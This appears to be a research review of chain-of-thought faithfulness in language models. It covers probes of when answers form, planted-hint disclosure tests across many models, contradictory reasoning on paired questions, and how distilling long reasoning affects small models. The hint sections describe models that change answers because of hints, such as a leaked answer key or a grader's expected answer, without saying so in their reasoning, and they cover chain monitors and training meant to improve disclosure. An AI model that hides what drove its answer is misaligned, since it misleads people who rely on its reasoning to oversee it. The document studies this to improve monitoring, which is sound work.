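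The probe started near chance for the 1.5-billion-parameter student and improved sharply only in the second half of the chain, while it did better from the beginning for the larger students. This fits the idea that a more able model needs its steps less on questions of a given difficulty. But the trend is not very regular, and Boppana and colleagues describe the results from 7 to 32 billion parameters as largely similar. They also found that the probes for the two largest students failed at many layers, possibly because training the probes was unstable. They left GPQA out of the size comparison because it was too hard for the small models, so they could not test whether the difference between easy and hard questions also holds for small models.

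A model's answer can be predictable early in a chain and still depend on the steps that follow. The model may lean towards the option it will eventually choose, but switch if a later step contradicts it. R1 did something like this on a Python question. It first leaned towards an answer that was right for Python 2, then corrected itself halfway through, when its reasoning identified the question as being about Python 3. The probe's prediction changed at about the same time. Probes can show when an answer becomes available, but a researcher would still have to change the steps to show that they no longer affect it.

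Researchers can also change the activations directly. *How does Chain of Thought Think?* (2025) transfers activations between two prompts that ask the same GSM8K question, using Pythia models with 70 million and 2.8 billion parameters. One prompt includes three worked solutions to other problems, and the other contains only the question. The experiment takes the activations at the last token of the prompt, before the model has written anything, so it can help explain how worked examples affect a model but can't test whether the answer depends on steps the model wrote itself.

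### Needing the steps and using them

Xin explains the conflicting results by how hard the task is for the model, which fits the capacity argument's premise about serial computation. Written steps help little if the task is too hard even with them, and they are optional once the model can answer directly. At difficulties between these two, a correct answer has to depend on the steps. As models in a family get larger, their reliance on written steps should therefore rise and then fall, with both changes occurring at smaller sizes on easy tasks than on hard ones.

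Much of the evidence fits this explanation. In Lanham and colleagues' study, reliance on the written steps peaked at 13 billion parameters for most of the multiple-choice datasets, and it was lower on easier sums. Xin saw no decline in reliance up to 14 billion parameters, on a task where capable models score at chance when they must answer directly after four or more swaps. If the explanation is right, the size at which reliance peaks should have fallen as small models have improved, so a finding about 13-billion-parameter models from 2023 may not apply to models of that size today.

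One result counts against it. Bentham and colleagues also gave Llama 2 addition problems with two-digit and three-digit numbers. The two-digit sums are easier, so reliance on the written steps should have peaked at a smaller model size for them, but it peaked at 13 billion parameters for both. They point out that three model sizes may be too few to show a shift, which seems fair given the gap between 13 and 70 billion.

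In Xin's results, Qwen3 14B appears to rely on its written steps for either 42% of the two-swap problems or nearly all of them, depending on the test. The model solves 58% of these problems without written steps and practically all of them with steps. Its two answers therefore agree 58% of the time, so by Lanham and colleagues' measure the steps would make a difference on only 42% of the problems. In the edit test, the model failed to follow at most 8 of 1,800 edits. Even if all 8 were among the 300 two-swap problems, it followed the edit on at least 97% of them.

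Comparing a model's answers with and without a chain shows whether it needs the written steps, while editing the chain shows whether it uses them when they are there. Qwen3 14B often doesn't need the steps on short problems but uses them anyway. Aravindan and Kejriwal's results suggest something similar for small models in mathematics, where leaving steps out lowered accuracy by about 10% and planting a wrong calculation lowered it by 50 to 60%. Task difficulty explains fairly well when a model needs written steps, but not when it will stop using steps it could do without. Xin expects models to stop using them on short problems, but that remains a prediction.

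The two-swap problems also cast doubt on Xin's explanation that models don't repair the planted arrangements because they would have to redo every earlier swap. In a two-swap problem, the edit comes after the first swap, so there is only one swap to redo, and the question gives the starting arrangement. The planted line is as easy to check as "9 × 4 = 15". The fixed format may be part of the reason models don't repair it, since it has no place for a sentence such as "wait, that's wrong". Repeating the test with free-form chains, both on problems that a model can solve directly and on problems that it can't, would show whether the format or the task makes the difference.

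A false step in a small model's written reasoning can lead to a wrong answer even when the model didn't need to write any steps. Suppose a 4-billion-parameter model can correctly answer a simple percentage question directly. Comparing its answers with and without written steps might suggest that the steps make no difference. But if the model writes "15% is 0.2", it may then multiply by 0.2 and get the answer wrong.

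## Do the steps disclose what influenced the answer?

A chain of thought can determine a model's answer without mentioning what led the model to write that chain. To test for this, researchers plant a hint in the question, so that they know one thing that influenced the answer and can check whether the chain mentions it.

### How the planted-hint test works

The tester asks the model a multiple-choice question twice, first without a hint and then with one pointing to a particular option, usually a wrong one. The tester keeps only the cases in which the answer switches to the hinted option. The disclosure rate is the share of these cases in which the model's chain of thought mentions the hint.

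*Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Turpin et al., 2023) introduced this kind of test. Cues such as the user's own suggested answer, or worked examples whose answer was always (A), swayed the models but did not appear in their chains of thought. *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen et al., 2025) used six kinds of hint and found disclosure rates of 25% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1.

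Selecting cases where the answer switched to the hinted option can include some where the hint had no effect. Suppose a hint changes a model's answers to 20 questions and the chain mentions the hint in 14 of them, a disclosure rate of 70%. If five more answers switch to the hinted option by chance, and their chains don't mention the hint, the measured rate falls to 14 out of 25, or 56%. A weak model's answers are likely to be less stable, so this error could make small models seem to disclose hints less often than they do.

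### Twelve reasoning models

Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, ran the test on 12 reasoning models described as open-weight, meaning that anyone can download their parameters. The 498 questions came from MMLU and GPQA-Diamond. Five of the hints added text:

- a Stanford professor's opinion;
- a claim that the model had chosen the option in an earlier conversation;
- a metadata tag containing an answer key;
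- a note on which answer the automatic grader expected;
- an answer taken from a database without authorization.

The sixth moved the target option to first place without adding any text, and Young left it out of the disclosure rates.

The five text hints changed the answer to the target in 10,276 of 29,880 attempts. Claude Sonnet 4 then judged whether each chain depended on the hint to reach its answer, a stricter test than whether the chain mentioned it. A second classifier searched for telltale phrases and sent any chain without a match to a panel of three language models. The overall disclosure rate was 69.7% according to Claude Sonnet 4 and 82.6% according to the second classifier.

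Several of the 12 are mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters, called active parameters, for each token. The number of active parameters determines how much computation a token takes, but the device has to store all the parameters. GPT-OSS-120B has fewer active parameters than a 7-billion-parameter model but would not fit on a phone.

| Model | Total parameters (billions) | Active parameters (billions) | Disclosure, Claude Sonnet 4 (%) | Disclosure, second classifier (%) |
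|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-3-7B | 7 | 7 | 56.9 | 80.2 |
| Nemotron-Nano-9B | 9 | 9 | 60.9 | 67.4 |
| ERNIE-4.5-21B | 21 | 3 | 62.8 | 75.1 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 27 | 27 | 68.3 | 98.9 |
| QwQ-32B | 32 | 32 | 56.3 | 66.5 |
| OLMo-3.1-32B | 32 | 32 | 81.0 | 71.9 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 117 | 5.1 | 84.9 | 94.7 |
| Step-3.5-Flash | 196 | 11 | 75.3 | 96.0 |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 230 | 10 | 73.1 | 91.2 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 671 | 37 | 74.8 | 94.8 |
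| DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale | 685 | 37 | 89.9 | 97.6 |

The twelfth model, Seed-1.6-Flash, has an undisclosed size and the lowest rate, 39.7%.

Young found almost no relation between disclosure and the logarithm of active parameters, with an R² of 0.07, and concluded that training matters more than scale. But the result depends on which parameters are counted. Across the 11 models in the table, disclosure tended to rise with the logarithm of total parameters, with an R² of about 0.55 using Claude's judgements and 0.49 using the second classifier's.

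That still doesn't show that size is the cause. The models come from different developers, who trained them differently, and the largest are also among the most accurate. Accuracy on the plain questions predicts disclosure nearly as well as total size does. Xin also cites a contrary result from MonitorBench, a 2026 benchmark, in which more capable models tended to be harder to monitor.

Only two of the models are small. Their disclosure rates are below average, but QwQ-32B's is no higher, and the 4-point gap between the two is within sampling error. The OLMo pair is the closest to a size comparison within one family, although the two models come from different releases. The larger OLMo model discloses far more often than the smaller one when Claude is the classifier, but less often with the second classifier.

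Chain length may have affected the judging. Young gave the panel only the first 4,000 characters of each chain, roughly 1,000 tokens, and the median chain from OLMo-3-7B, the smallest model, has 3,818 tokens. If Claude's prompt had the same limit, Claude received about a quarter of a typical chain from that model. Truncation can't be the whole explanation, since OLMo-3.1-32B produces chains almost as long and Claude rated it highly.

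### Which hints go unmentioned

Disclosure rates, as judged by Claude, also varied with the kind of hint: 35.5% for the earlier conversation, 53.9% for the professor, 69.9% for the metadata, 77.7% for the grader and 79.4% for the unauthorized answer. Young suggests that models are less likely to report social pressure than rule-breaking, perhaps because their training encourages them to flag ethical problems.

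The disclosure rate for the professor's opinion depends heavily on the classifier, and the second one put it at 97.3%. Most of these chains apparently mention the professor without presenting the opinion as a reason for the answer. *Unspoken Hints* (2025) found the opposite pattern to Young's. Its models mentioned flattering or authority-based hints more readily than leaked answers, and their chains' acknowledgment rate for plain, correct hints was often below 10%.

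Chance may explain part of the low disclosure rate for the earlier-conversation hint. Reordering the options moved answers to the target in 186 of 5,976 attempts (3.1%), a rough estimate of how often answers change when there is no text to disclose. The earlier-conversation hint moved answers to the target in only 10.9% of attempts. If 3.1 points of that were chance, the disclosure rate among answers the hint influenced would be about 50% instead of 35.5%.

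Rates from different studies are even harder to compare. DeepSeek-R1 scored 39% in Chen and colleagues' test and 74.8% in Young's, which used more explicit hints and a different judge. Those two scores differ by more than the scores of the smallest and largest models in the table.

Disclosure also depends on which text the user can see. A keyword search found the hint in about 87.5% of the models' reasoning but only 28.6% of their final answers, and GPT-OSS-120B's answers never mentioned it. An application that hides the reasoning therefore removes most of the disclosure. Showing both would still leave some influence undisclosed, since *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (Young, 2026) found no acknowledgement in the reasoning or the answer in 11.8% of influenced cases.

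### Chat models from 3 billion parameters up

Smaller chat models disclose much less. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* tested Llama 3.2 3B, Gemma 3 4B and Llama 3 8B on three sets of reasoning questions. When models switched their answers after a hint was added, at least 80% of their chains of thought omitted the hint. Nearly all did when the hint was a metadata tag or a row of black squares marking an option. Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen3 32B also often omitted the hint, although the rate fell as low as 65% on one dataset.

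The judge in that study was poor at identifying which chains mentioned the hint. Only 36% of the chains it flagged did mention the hint, and it flagged only 31% of the chains that did. But its false positives and misses largely cancel in the total. These two rates and the judge's 80% agreement with human labels imply that it flagged about 14% of the checked chains, while people flagged about 16%.

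The paper argues that many omissions reflect incomplete reporting, because the same model may mention the hint on another attempt. In sets of 16 chains that had all followed the professor's hint, Gemma 3 4B mentioned the hint at least once nearly 90% of the time. But a model that mentions the hint in only 13% of its chains would reach 89% in 16 independent attempts, and someone who reads a single chain would still usually miss the influence.

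Hase and Potts (2026), in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, provide a cleaner comparison by size, with three chat models from the Qwen3 family that have 4, 30 and 235 billion parameters. They measure disclosure by how useful the chain is to a reader. A second language model, the monitor, sees the hinted question, the chain and the answer, and predicts what the model would have answered without the hint. The score is

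G-mean = √(recall × specificity).

Recall is the share of influenced answers that the monitor catches, and specificity is the share of uninfluenced answers that it correctly leaves alone. The score therefore also falls when a chain attributes the answer to a hint that made no difference.

The 4-billion-parameter model and the 235-billion-parameter model both scored 35%, so the larger model was no easier to monitor despite being almost 60 times the size. If the monitor had raised no false alarms, that score would mean it caught about 12% of the influenced answers (0.35 squared).

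Hase and Potts trained the models to disclose a hint's influence. When a chain misled the monitor, they had the model rewrite it to state that influence, allowing up to ten attempts to get a correct prediction from the monitor. They then trained the model to prefer the rewritten chain to the original. On kinds of hint absent from training, the score rose to 61% for the 4-billion-parameter model and 70% for the largest, which improved more.

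The training doesn't stop a model from following hints. In one example, a user asks whether it was wrong to eat her husband's last doughnut and adds that she thinks it wasn't. gpt-oss-120b agreed with her both before and after training. Before training, its chain of thought mentioned her opinion but justified the verdict by calling the offence minor. After training, the chain described the act as inconsiderate, then gave her view as the reason for changing the answer, so a reader could see that her opinion had influenced the verdict.

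Accuracy usually fell by only one or two points. Instructions alone worked less well, and even the best prompt left the largest Qwen3 model 25 points behind the trained version. The gains barely extended to hints against an option, such as a note marking it as incorrect. That model's score rose from 53% to 57% on these hints, compared with 34% to 72% on hints in favour of an option.

### Steps that carry a hint without naming it

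A model can rely heavily on its steps yet rarely mention a hint in them, because the hint can change the answer by changing the steps, as in the sum with the professor's hint. On a factual question, the model may recall only the facts that support the professor's option and then base its answer on them.

*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* separates the hint's effect through the chain from its direct effect by swapping chains. Suppose option B has a probability of 10% when the model gets the plain question with the chain it wrote for that question. Replacing only the chain with one written under the hint raises the probability to 40%, while adding only the hint raises it to 30%. The hint then has an effect of 30 points through the chain and 20 points directly. The experiment used chains that never mentioned the professor, and the effect through the chain was above zero for all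 three small models on all three sets of questions. This effect was larger than the direct effect on two of the sets for Llama 3 8B, but smaller on two for Gemma 3 4B.

Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Analysing Chain of Thought Dynamics*, found the same combination in models of 7 and 8 billion parameters distilled from DeepSeek-R1. The probability of the hinted answer, measured after each step, often rose as the chain went on, even though the chain never acknowledged the hint. In QwQ-32B, by contrast, they found chains that acknowledged the hint while the answer's probability stayed high and nearly flat from the start. Those chains disclosed the influence but did little to produce the answer. A model may therefore rely heavily on its steps, as Xin found for the more capable models of up to 14 billion parameters, without disclosing what shaped them.

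### When a small model may not register the hint

A model can omit a hint because it never processed the hint as a reason. To write "the professor thinks it's B, so I'll choose B", it has to connect the remark to the question, give it weight and keep track of it while writing. A very small model might fail at any of these. If its answer doesn't change, the test excludes the case. In Young's study, hints swayed OLMo-3-7B in 26% of attempts and Nemotron-Nano-9B in 25%, compared with 45% for Qwen3.5-27B. Both smaller models were among the four least swayed, but the much larger MiniMax-M2.5 had the lowest rate, 20%, so resistance to hints isn't specific to small models.

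The answer might also change without the model treating the remark as evidence. The letter B in the prompt could make B a more likely output, much as some small models favour option A whatever the question. The test would count this as an undisclosed influence, although the model may have had no representation of a professor's advice to report. In a cruder failure, Llama 3 8B produced empty or garbled reasoning chains after some hints, and these can't disclose anything.

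These explanations are untested for the smallest models, because none of the planted-hint experiments described here used a model with a published size below 3 billion parameters. To separate the explanations, researchers could add an irrelevant sentence containing the same letter, such as "This file is in folder B", and see whether it changes answers as often as the professor's suggestion does. They could also ask the model afterwards what the professor thought. If it can't answer, the lack of any mention in its chain is little evidence that it was concealing the influence.

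### Contradictory reasons without a planted hint

Undisclosed influences also affect answers to ordinary questions. In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2026) asked models 4,834 pairs of questions such as "Is X south of Y?" and "Is Y south of X?", where exactly one answer in each pair should be yes. When asked whether the Ajay River in India is south of the Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina, Gemini 2.5 Flash answered no, giving as its reason that the two lie in different hemispheres. When the names were reversed, it usually answered no again, this time on the grounds that "south of" means little for places on different continents.

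To exclude ordinary slips, the researchers sampled ten answers to each question. They counted a pair only if accuracy on its two versions differed by at least 50 points, the model leaned towards yes or no across that whole group of questions, and the errors went in that direction. When they sampled 100 answers per question for eight of the models, about 76% of the flagged pairs still met the criteria.

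GPT-4o-mini had the highest rate of contradictory pairs, 13.5%, compared with 0.4% for the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. OpenAI has not published the size of either model, so this is only suggestive evidence about scale. Among models of stated size, Qwen 32B had a rate of 4.5% and Llama 3.3 70B had 2.1%. Arcuschin and colleagues tested no model with a stated size below 32 billion parameters. Letting GPT-4o-mini answer "N/A" lowered its rate only to 12.8%.

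A small model might well do worse on this test, but the result would be harder to interpret because its recall is unreliable, and rewording a question can change which facts a model recalls. In the median model with enough flagged pairs to analyse, 52% of those pairs differed only in the facts the model gave, such as two different release dates for the same film. Another 18% differed only in the argument, which faulty recall can't explain. For a small model, supplying the relevant dates or coordinates in the question would remove most of the recall problem and make the undisclosed bias towards yes or no easier to see.

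## What small models learn from a larger model's reasoning

Several of the small reasoning models in the earlier tests, including DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, learned to write chains of thought by imitating a much larger model. A small model trained this way may learn how the larger model reasons, or only how it writes.

### The procedure and its loss

Kajitsuka, Honda and Takase (2026), in *Revisiting the Capacity Gap in Chain-of-Thought Distillation from a Practical Perspective*, set out the usual procedure:

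1. Collect questions *x* with known answers *y*.
2. Have the teacher write a chain *r* and an answer *ŷ* for each question.
3. Keep only the examples where *ŷ* = *y*.
4. Adjust the student's parameters to minimise a loss on those examples.

The loss is the negative log-likelihood of the teacher's text,

*L* = −Σ log *P*(*r*, *ŷ* | *x*),

where *P* is the probability that the student gives to the chain and answer, and the sum runs over the examples kept. Each term is itself a sum over tokens:

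log *P*(*r*, *ŷ* | *x*) = Σₜ log *P*(token *t* | *x*, tokens 1 to *t* − 1).

A token to which the student gives a probability of 90% adds 0.11 to the loss, and one at 10% adds 2.30. Training therefore focuses most on the parts of the teacher's text that the student predicts poorly, whether that is a clever substitution or the word "Wait". Each token has the same weight, so if a chain has 1,000 tokens and the answer has three, the answer supplies only three of the 1,003 terms in the loss.

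The student could learn more if it were also trained on the probability the teacher gave to every possible token. Kajitsuka and colleagues point out that companies often keep these probabilities private, and that two model families may split the same text into different tokens. Most developers therefore train on the text alone.

### What the loss does not check

The filter in the third step checks only the final answer, so a chain like Advani's faulty sum would pass, and the student would learn to write its false steps.

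The procedure also does not adjust for what the student already knows. Suppose a teacher's solution to a physics problem includes the line "mercury has a density of 13.6 grams per cubic centimetre". A student that has stored this figure learns when to use it, but one that hasn't may memorise it, or may learn only to state a density confidently in solutions of this kind. It might then answer a question about glycerine with a plausible number, much like the guessing that Kalai and colleagues describe.

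A third gap concerns the student's own mistakes. In training, the student predicts each token from the teacher's earlier tokens, but in use it has to continue from its own. Researchers call this mismatch exposure bias. Once the student makes an error, it has to continue a kind of text it may never have trained on. Long chains from a reasoning model include some examples of recovery, because the teacher sometimes corrects its own mistakes, but a small student's mistakes may be more elementary.

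### Training on 8,000 long chains

Luo, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Through the Valley*, measured how training on long chains of reasoning affects small models. They trained nine chat models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters on between 8,000 and 220,000 mathematics problems, each with a solution by DeepSeek-R1 that reached the right answer. They then averaged each model's accuracy over three mathematics tests.

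After 8,000 chains, accuracy had dropped in all three model families. Gemma 3 1B fell to about a quarter of its original score, and even Qwen2.5 14B fell from 50% to 45%. Accuracy recovered with more chains, and larger models recovered sooner. Qwen2.5 14B was well above its original score after 16,000 chains, and Qwen2.5 1.5B was slightly above its own after 32,000. But two of the smallest models had still not recovered after 220,000 chains. Qwen2.5 0.5B scored 11%, down from 14%, and Gemma 3 1B scored 15%, down from 24%.

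Luo and colleagues varied other training settings along with the number of chains. They raised the batch size, the number of examples behind each adjustment to the parameters, from 8 for the smallest set to 128 for the two largest, but kept the learning rate, which sets the size of each adjustment, the same. They also went through the smaller sets more often, so every run made between 3,000 and 4,000 adjustments. With 8,000 chains, each adjustment used a sixteenth as many examples as with the two largest sets and was therefore noisier. Some of the early damage may come from these settings, and training on 8,000 chains in larger batches would show how much.

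Luo and colleagues instead propose that the student first copies the surface of long reasoning, then makes more errors because it writes more. The evidence for the copying is strong. Training the Qwen models on 8,000 chains raised the share of responses containing some self-checking from under 5% to about 75%. In the 1.5- and 3-billion-parameter models, responses with self-checking were about 2,000 tokens longer than those without it.

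The researchers tested whether longer responses contain more errors by using arithmetic expressions with 5 to 15 operations, which require almost no knowledge beyond arithmetic. Training on 8,000 chains lowered Qwen2.5 7B's accuracy by 30% and lengthened its average response from about 600 tokens to 3,600.

In one problem, Qwen2.5 3B had to calculate (14 × 21 × 38 + 32 + 23 + 31 + 3) − 11 + 59 + 71 + 60. Before the training, it gave the correct answer, 11,440, in a few lines. After training on 8,000 chains, it correctly reached 11,250, but then wrote that adding 50 gives 11,290 and ended at 11,430. It rechecked the addition, made the same mistake and wrote "Correct" after it. It also grouped the numbers differently and got 11,340, which was wrong too, but rejected that result by falsely claiming that the grouping broke the order of operations. The response ran past 5,000 tokens. The same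 model trained on 64,000 chains checked its work in a similar style and got 11,440.

This example only partly supports the idea that errors accumulate with length. Splitting 59 into 50 and 9 added an operation that could go wrong, but the decisive error came on the first pass, before the long stretch of checking, which failed to fix it. The student had learned to write checks without learning to find its own error, as exposure bias would predict. Across the training sets, accuracy rose as responses got shorter, but this doesn't show which caused the other.

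The damage carried over into reinforcement learning. Luo and colleagues trained three Qwen2.5 models, with 0.5, 1.5 and 3 billion parameters, on about 8,000 mathematics problems with an outcome reward. Models first trained on 8,000 long chains stayed below those that had skipped distillation, while models first trained on 128,000 finished well above both groups. Distillation had left the 0.5-billion-parameter model worse than before, but reinforcement learning then improved its score by more than 60%, to 13% above the baseline. These appear to be relative gains, so if the original accuracy was 14%, the final advantage would be about two percentage points.

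### Copied phrases and copied length

Small student models also copy reflection outside mathematics. *Marco-o1 v2* (Yin, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) describes a distilled model that had to translate a Chinese greeting into English. It produced acceptable translations but kept adding "Wait" and "Alternatively" and never gave a final answer.

Four chat models with 1 to 8 billion parameters were trained on Sky-T1, a set of reasoning chains from the model QwQ that works well for student models with 32 billion parameters. Llama 3.1 8B's score on school mathematics fell only from 85.5 to 84.8, but its score for following English instructions fell from 76.2 to 31.6. Qwen2.5 1.5B's score on the same instruction test fell from 43.8 to 11.8. Testing only mathematics could miss most of this damage.

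The same four students mostly improved when Yin and colleagues built the chains differently. They had two ordinary chat models of about 70 billion parameters explore a tree of possible steps, each with a set role such as dividing up the task or checking a result. One model wrote most steps, the other did the checking, and the researchers kept paths that led to the right answer. On MATH, a set of competition problems, these chains raised Qwen2.5 1.5B's score from 38.4 to 46.8, while Sky-T1 had lowered it to 34.4. Small students can therefore benefit from larger models' reasoning. The two sets of chains came from different teachers and methods, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the copied phrases.

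Later training could bring the endless reflection back. When the researchers trained the improved Llama 3.1 8B to prefer correct reasoning chains to incorrect ones, the share of MATH questions it left unanswered rose from 5% to 32%. Several changes, including adding the ordinary imitation loss to the training objective, lowered it to about 6%.

Student models can also copy the length of a teacher's reasoning without learning when length is useful. *Hán Dān Xué Bù (Mimicry) or Qīng Chū Yú Lán (Mastery)?* (Hu, Peng and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 14 models by correlating the length of each model's reasoning with the time people took to solve the same problems, which ranged from arithmetic to everyday judgements about causes. A high correlation means that a model writes more on problems that people find harder.

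The correlation was 0.64 for DeepSeek-R1. It averaged 0.34 for six students distilled from R1, with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters, and 0.53 for the ordinary chat versions of the same six models. The students also did not share R1's pattern of long and short chains. Their correlation with R1's chain lengths averaged 0.32, compared with 0.39 for the chat versions, although this difference could be due to chance. Hu and colleagues attribute the problem to the training loss, which weights every token equally and so gives the student no signal about which parts of a long chain helped the teacher reach the answer.

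They also propose a "Linear Inflation Law", under which distillation multiplies the length of a model's output by about 2.44 regardless of the problem's difficulty. This can't be true of individual problems, because the correlations are calculated from the logarithms of length and time. Multiplying every length by 2.44 would only have added a constant to the logarithms and left the students' correlation at 0.53. The multiplier comes from comparing tokens per correct answer, and it must average over problems whose chains grew by very different amounts.

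The students' token use matched human effort less closely than the chat versions' did, but the students solved more problems, averaging 90.0% correct compared with 85.7%. The gap was wider at 1.5 billion parameters, where the students got 77.7% right and the chat versions 69.3%.

### Long or short chains, large or small teachers

If small students copy long reasoning badly, simpler chains might teach them more. Li, Yue and colleagues (2025) tested this on ten students in *Small Models Struggle to Learn from Strong Reasoners*, using solutions to the MATH training problems. They compared long chains from QwQ-32B-Preview with short ones from Qwen2.5 32B, and chains from a 72-billion-parameter teacher with those from a 3-billion-parameter one. In each comparison they kept only the problems both teachers had solved. The table gives the average score on five mathematics tests for nine of the students.

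| Student | Long chains | Short chains | 72B teacher | 3B teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 14.8 | 19.5 | 16.9 | 20.4 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 27.0 | 34.2 | 32.2 | 33.0 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 40.3 | 43.4 | 39.7 | 39.4 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 48.9 | 47.2 | 48.9 | 42.3 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 59.2 | 54.3 | 52.9 | 49.9 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 73.0 | 59.3 | 59.5 | 53.0 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 15.8 | 19.5 | 16.5 | 18.5 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 32.5 | 33.1 | 32.8 | 31.2 |
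| Llama 3.1 8B | 35.2 | 31.5 | 25.6 | 25.1 |

Li and colleagues conclude that models of up to 3 billion parameters tend to learn better from short reasoning chains and from small teachers, which they call the small model learnability gap. All five models in that range did learn better from short chains, but only three learned better from the small teacher.

The evidence on teacher size is also weaker than it looks from the averages. Two of the five tests have only 30 and 40 questions, so a single question moves a student's average by 0.5 to 0.7 points. Qwen2.5 0.5B averaged 3.5 points higher with the small teacher, but 2.5 of those points come from five questions on one of these two tests. On MATH, which has 5,000 test problems, the small teacher's advantage was only 0.9 points, while the advantage of short chains over long ones was 8.4. In mathematics, there is good evidence that very small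 students learn less from long chains than from short ones, but little evidence that they learn less from large teachers than from small ones.

Parameter count doesn't fully explain the gap. Training on long reasoning chains hurt Qwen2.5-Math 1.5B, which is specialised in mathematics, much less than the general model of the same size. Li and colleagues suspect that small students lack knowledge the chains require. The training loss doesn't measure whether a student has that knowledge.

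The proposed remedy, Mix Distillation, trains the student on long and short reasoning chains in a 1:4 ratio, or on chains from a large and a small teacher in the same ratio. Mixing lengths gave Qwen2.5 3B an average score of 45.9, compared with 40.3 for long chains alone and 43.4 for short chains alone. Mixing teachers gave it 45.8, compared with 39.7 for the large teacher alone and 39.4 for the small teacher alone. The student trained on mixed lengths wrote about 1,250 tokens per response, compared with 580 for the student trained on short chains and 3,380 for the one trained on long chains.

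### Is the student better than before?

That table shows only scores after distillation. Kajitsuka and colleagues repeated the experiment on the Qwen2.5 students with the published data and code, and included the students' scores before distillation. In most cases, distillation had made the student worse, so choosing between long and short chains mostly means choosing the less harmful option. Their explanation is that recent chat models already reason well about mathematics, and that imitating another model overwrites part of that ability.

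Kajitsuka and colleagues also found a problem with the evidence for Mix Distillation. Li and colleagues' code used batches ten times as large for the mixed data, so the student received a tenth as many weight updates and stayed closer to its original state, which was better. When Kajitsuka and colleagues used equal batches, a 7-billion-parameter student did at least as well with the large teacher alone as with the mixture. They didn't repeat the test at 3 billion parameters or with reasoning of mixed lengths. Mixing may still help in those cases, but the published gains are not good evidence that it does.

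A more realistic trial used 15 tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of language and logic puzzles. These tasks were chosen because the students had more to learn on them; the teachers had outscored the students by more than 30 points on average. The students were Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. Each teacher contributed every problem it had solved, as it would in practice. Distillation now consistently improved the students on 11 of the 15 tasks in the comparison of teacher sizes and on 10 in the comparison of chain lengths.

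Kajitsuka and colleagues counted a task as showing a capacity gap if the smallest students did better with the weaker teacher and this advantage shrank or reversed as students grew. Eight of 11 tasks showed a gap for teacher size, but only two of 10 did for chain length. With teachers from the Gemma 2 family, one task in five showed a gap. They conclude that the capacity gap does not consistently dominate, but this fits their chain-length results better than their teacher-size results.

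They also ran a version limited to problems that both teachers had solved, so that each pair of teachers supplied the same number of chains. Averaging their published results over the 15 tasks gives these scores:

| Qwen2.5 student | Long chains | Short chains | 72B teacher | 14B teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 46.5 | 44.6 | 39.7 | 44.0 |
| 1.5B | 64.3 | 63.1 | 66.0 | 64.7 |
| 3B | 74.0 | 71.7 | 72.5 | 74.1 |
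| 7B | 79.7 | 80.3 | 79.2 | 79.9 |

Most of these differences could be due to chance, since each task has only about 100 test questions and the researchers trained each student once. The clearest exception is the 0.5-billion-parameter student, which scored four points lower with the 72-billion-parameter teacher. Long chains didn't harm this student's performance, even though the same model wrote the long chains in Li and colleagues' experiment. The harm from long chains in mathematics therefore can't come from a general limit on what a model of that size can learn.

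Some students made very large gains in this version. Before distillation, Qwen2.5 1.5B got 16% right when tracking seven objects through a series of swaps, about the same as guessing. Afterwards it got at least 93% right with each of the four kinds of chain. As with Xin's boxes, each step is easy and the hard part is keeping a written record. Distillation seems to help most when the chains demonstrate a procedure that the student can carry out but wasn't using. These scores measure only final answers, so they don't show how reliable the students' individual steps became.

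Stronger teachers had a clear advantage on two tasks, closing sequences of brackets and sorting words, where they had solved 1.3 to 1.9 times as many problems as the weaker ones. On the bracket task, students of the 72- and 14-billion-parameter teachers differed by 18.5 points on average when trained on all of their teacher's correct reasoning chains, but by only 0.25 points when trained on equal numbers of chains. The larger teacher's advantage on that task came almost entirely from solving more problems, so a weaker teacher might do nearly as well if it could supply as many correct chains.

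## How distillation and reinforcement learning change the reliability of steps

A distilled student can answer more questions correctly while writing more false steps. Jiang, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Better Accuracies, Worse Reasoning*, showed this by grading the steps of the same model before and after distillation on medical questions.

### One student before and after

The student was Qwen3 8B, and the teacher was the much larger DeepSeek-V3.2. The researchers followed the usual distillation procedure with training questions from MedQA, a set of multiple-choice questions based on the US medical licensing exam. They trained the student with LoRA, a form of supervised fine-tuning that reduces compute by adjusting only a small number of added parameters.

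The student was tested on 1,273 other MedQA questions. With one chain per question, its accuracy rose from 72.9% to 76.3%. With the most common answer from 64 chains, accuracy rose from 74.7% to 84.4%. The student's confidence also matched its results better. Expected calibration error, the average gap between confidence and accuracy, fell from 0.096 to 0.034.

The researchers then took one chain per question and had another language model, Kimi-K2.6, judge each step separately. They gave it the question, the options, the correct answer and the step, and told it to ignore tone and decide only whether the step contained a factual error. Excluding steps the judge marked as uncertain, the error rate was 30.6% for the student before distillation and 50.3% afterwards. The teacher's rate was 17.3%, so the distilled student's steps were less reliable than those of both the teacher and the original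 student. This test covers only part of step validity, because a judge that receives one step at a time can't check whether it follows from the others.

The student's chains also became shorter. By the published counts, the average chain went from 5.6 correct and 2.4 false steps to 3.2 of each. The error rate therefore rose partly because the number of false steps increased by about a third and partly because the student wrote fewer correct ones.

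### Does the result depend on the judge?

Jiang and colleagues repeated the comparison in several ways. The table gives the percentage of steps judged false.

| Check | Before | After | Teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main audit (Kimi-K2.6) | 30.6 | 50.3 | 17.3 |
| Only questions answered correctly both times | 22.1 | 37.5 | – |
| Correct answer hidden from the judge | 28.8 | 46.2 | – |
| Writing styles swapped | 26.1 | 47.7 | – |
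| GLM-4-32B as judge | 9.7 | 17.3 | 6.9 |
| Hunyuan-A13B as judge | 18.2 | 26.0 | 12.7 |
| Clinician | 27.4 | 40.7 | 2.4 |

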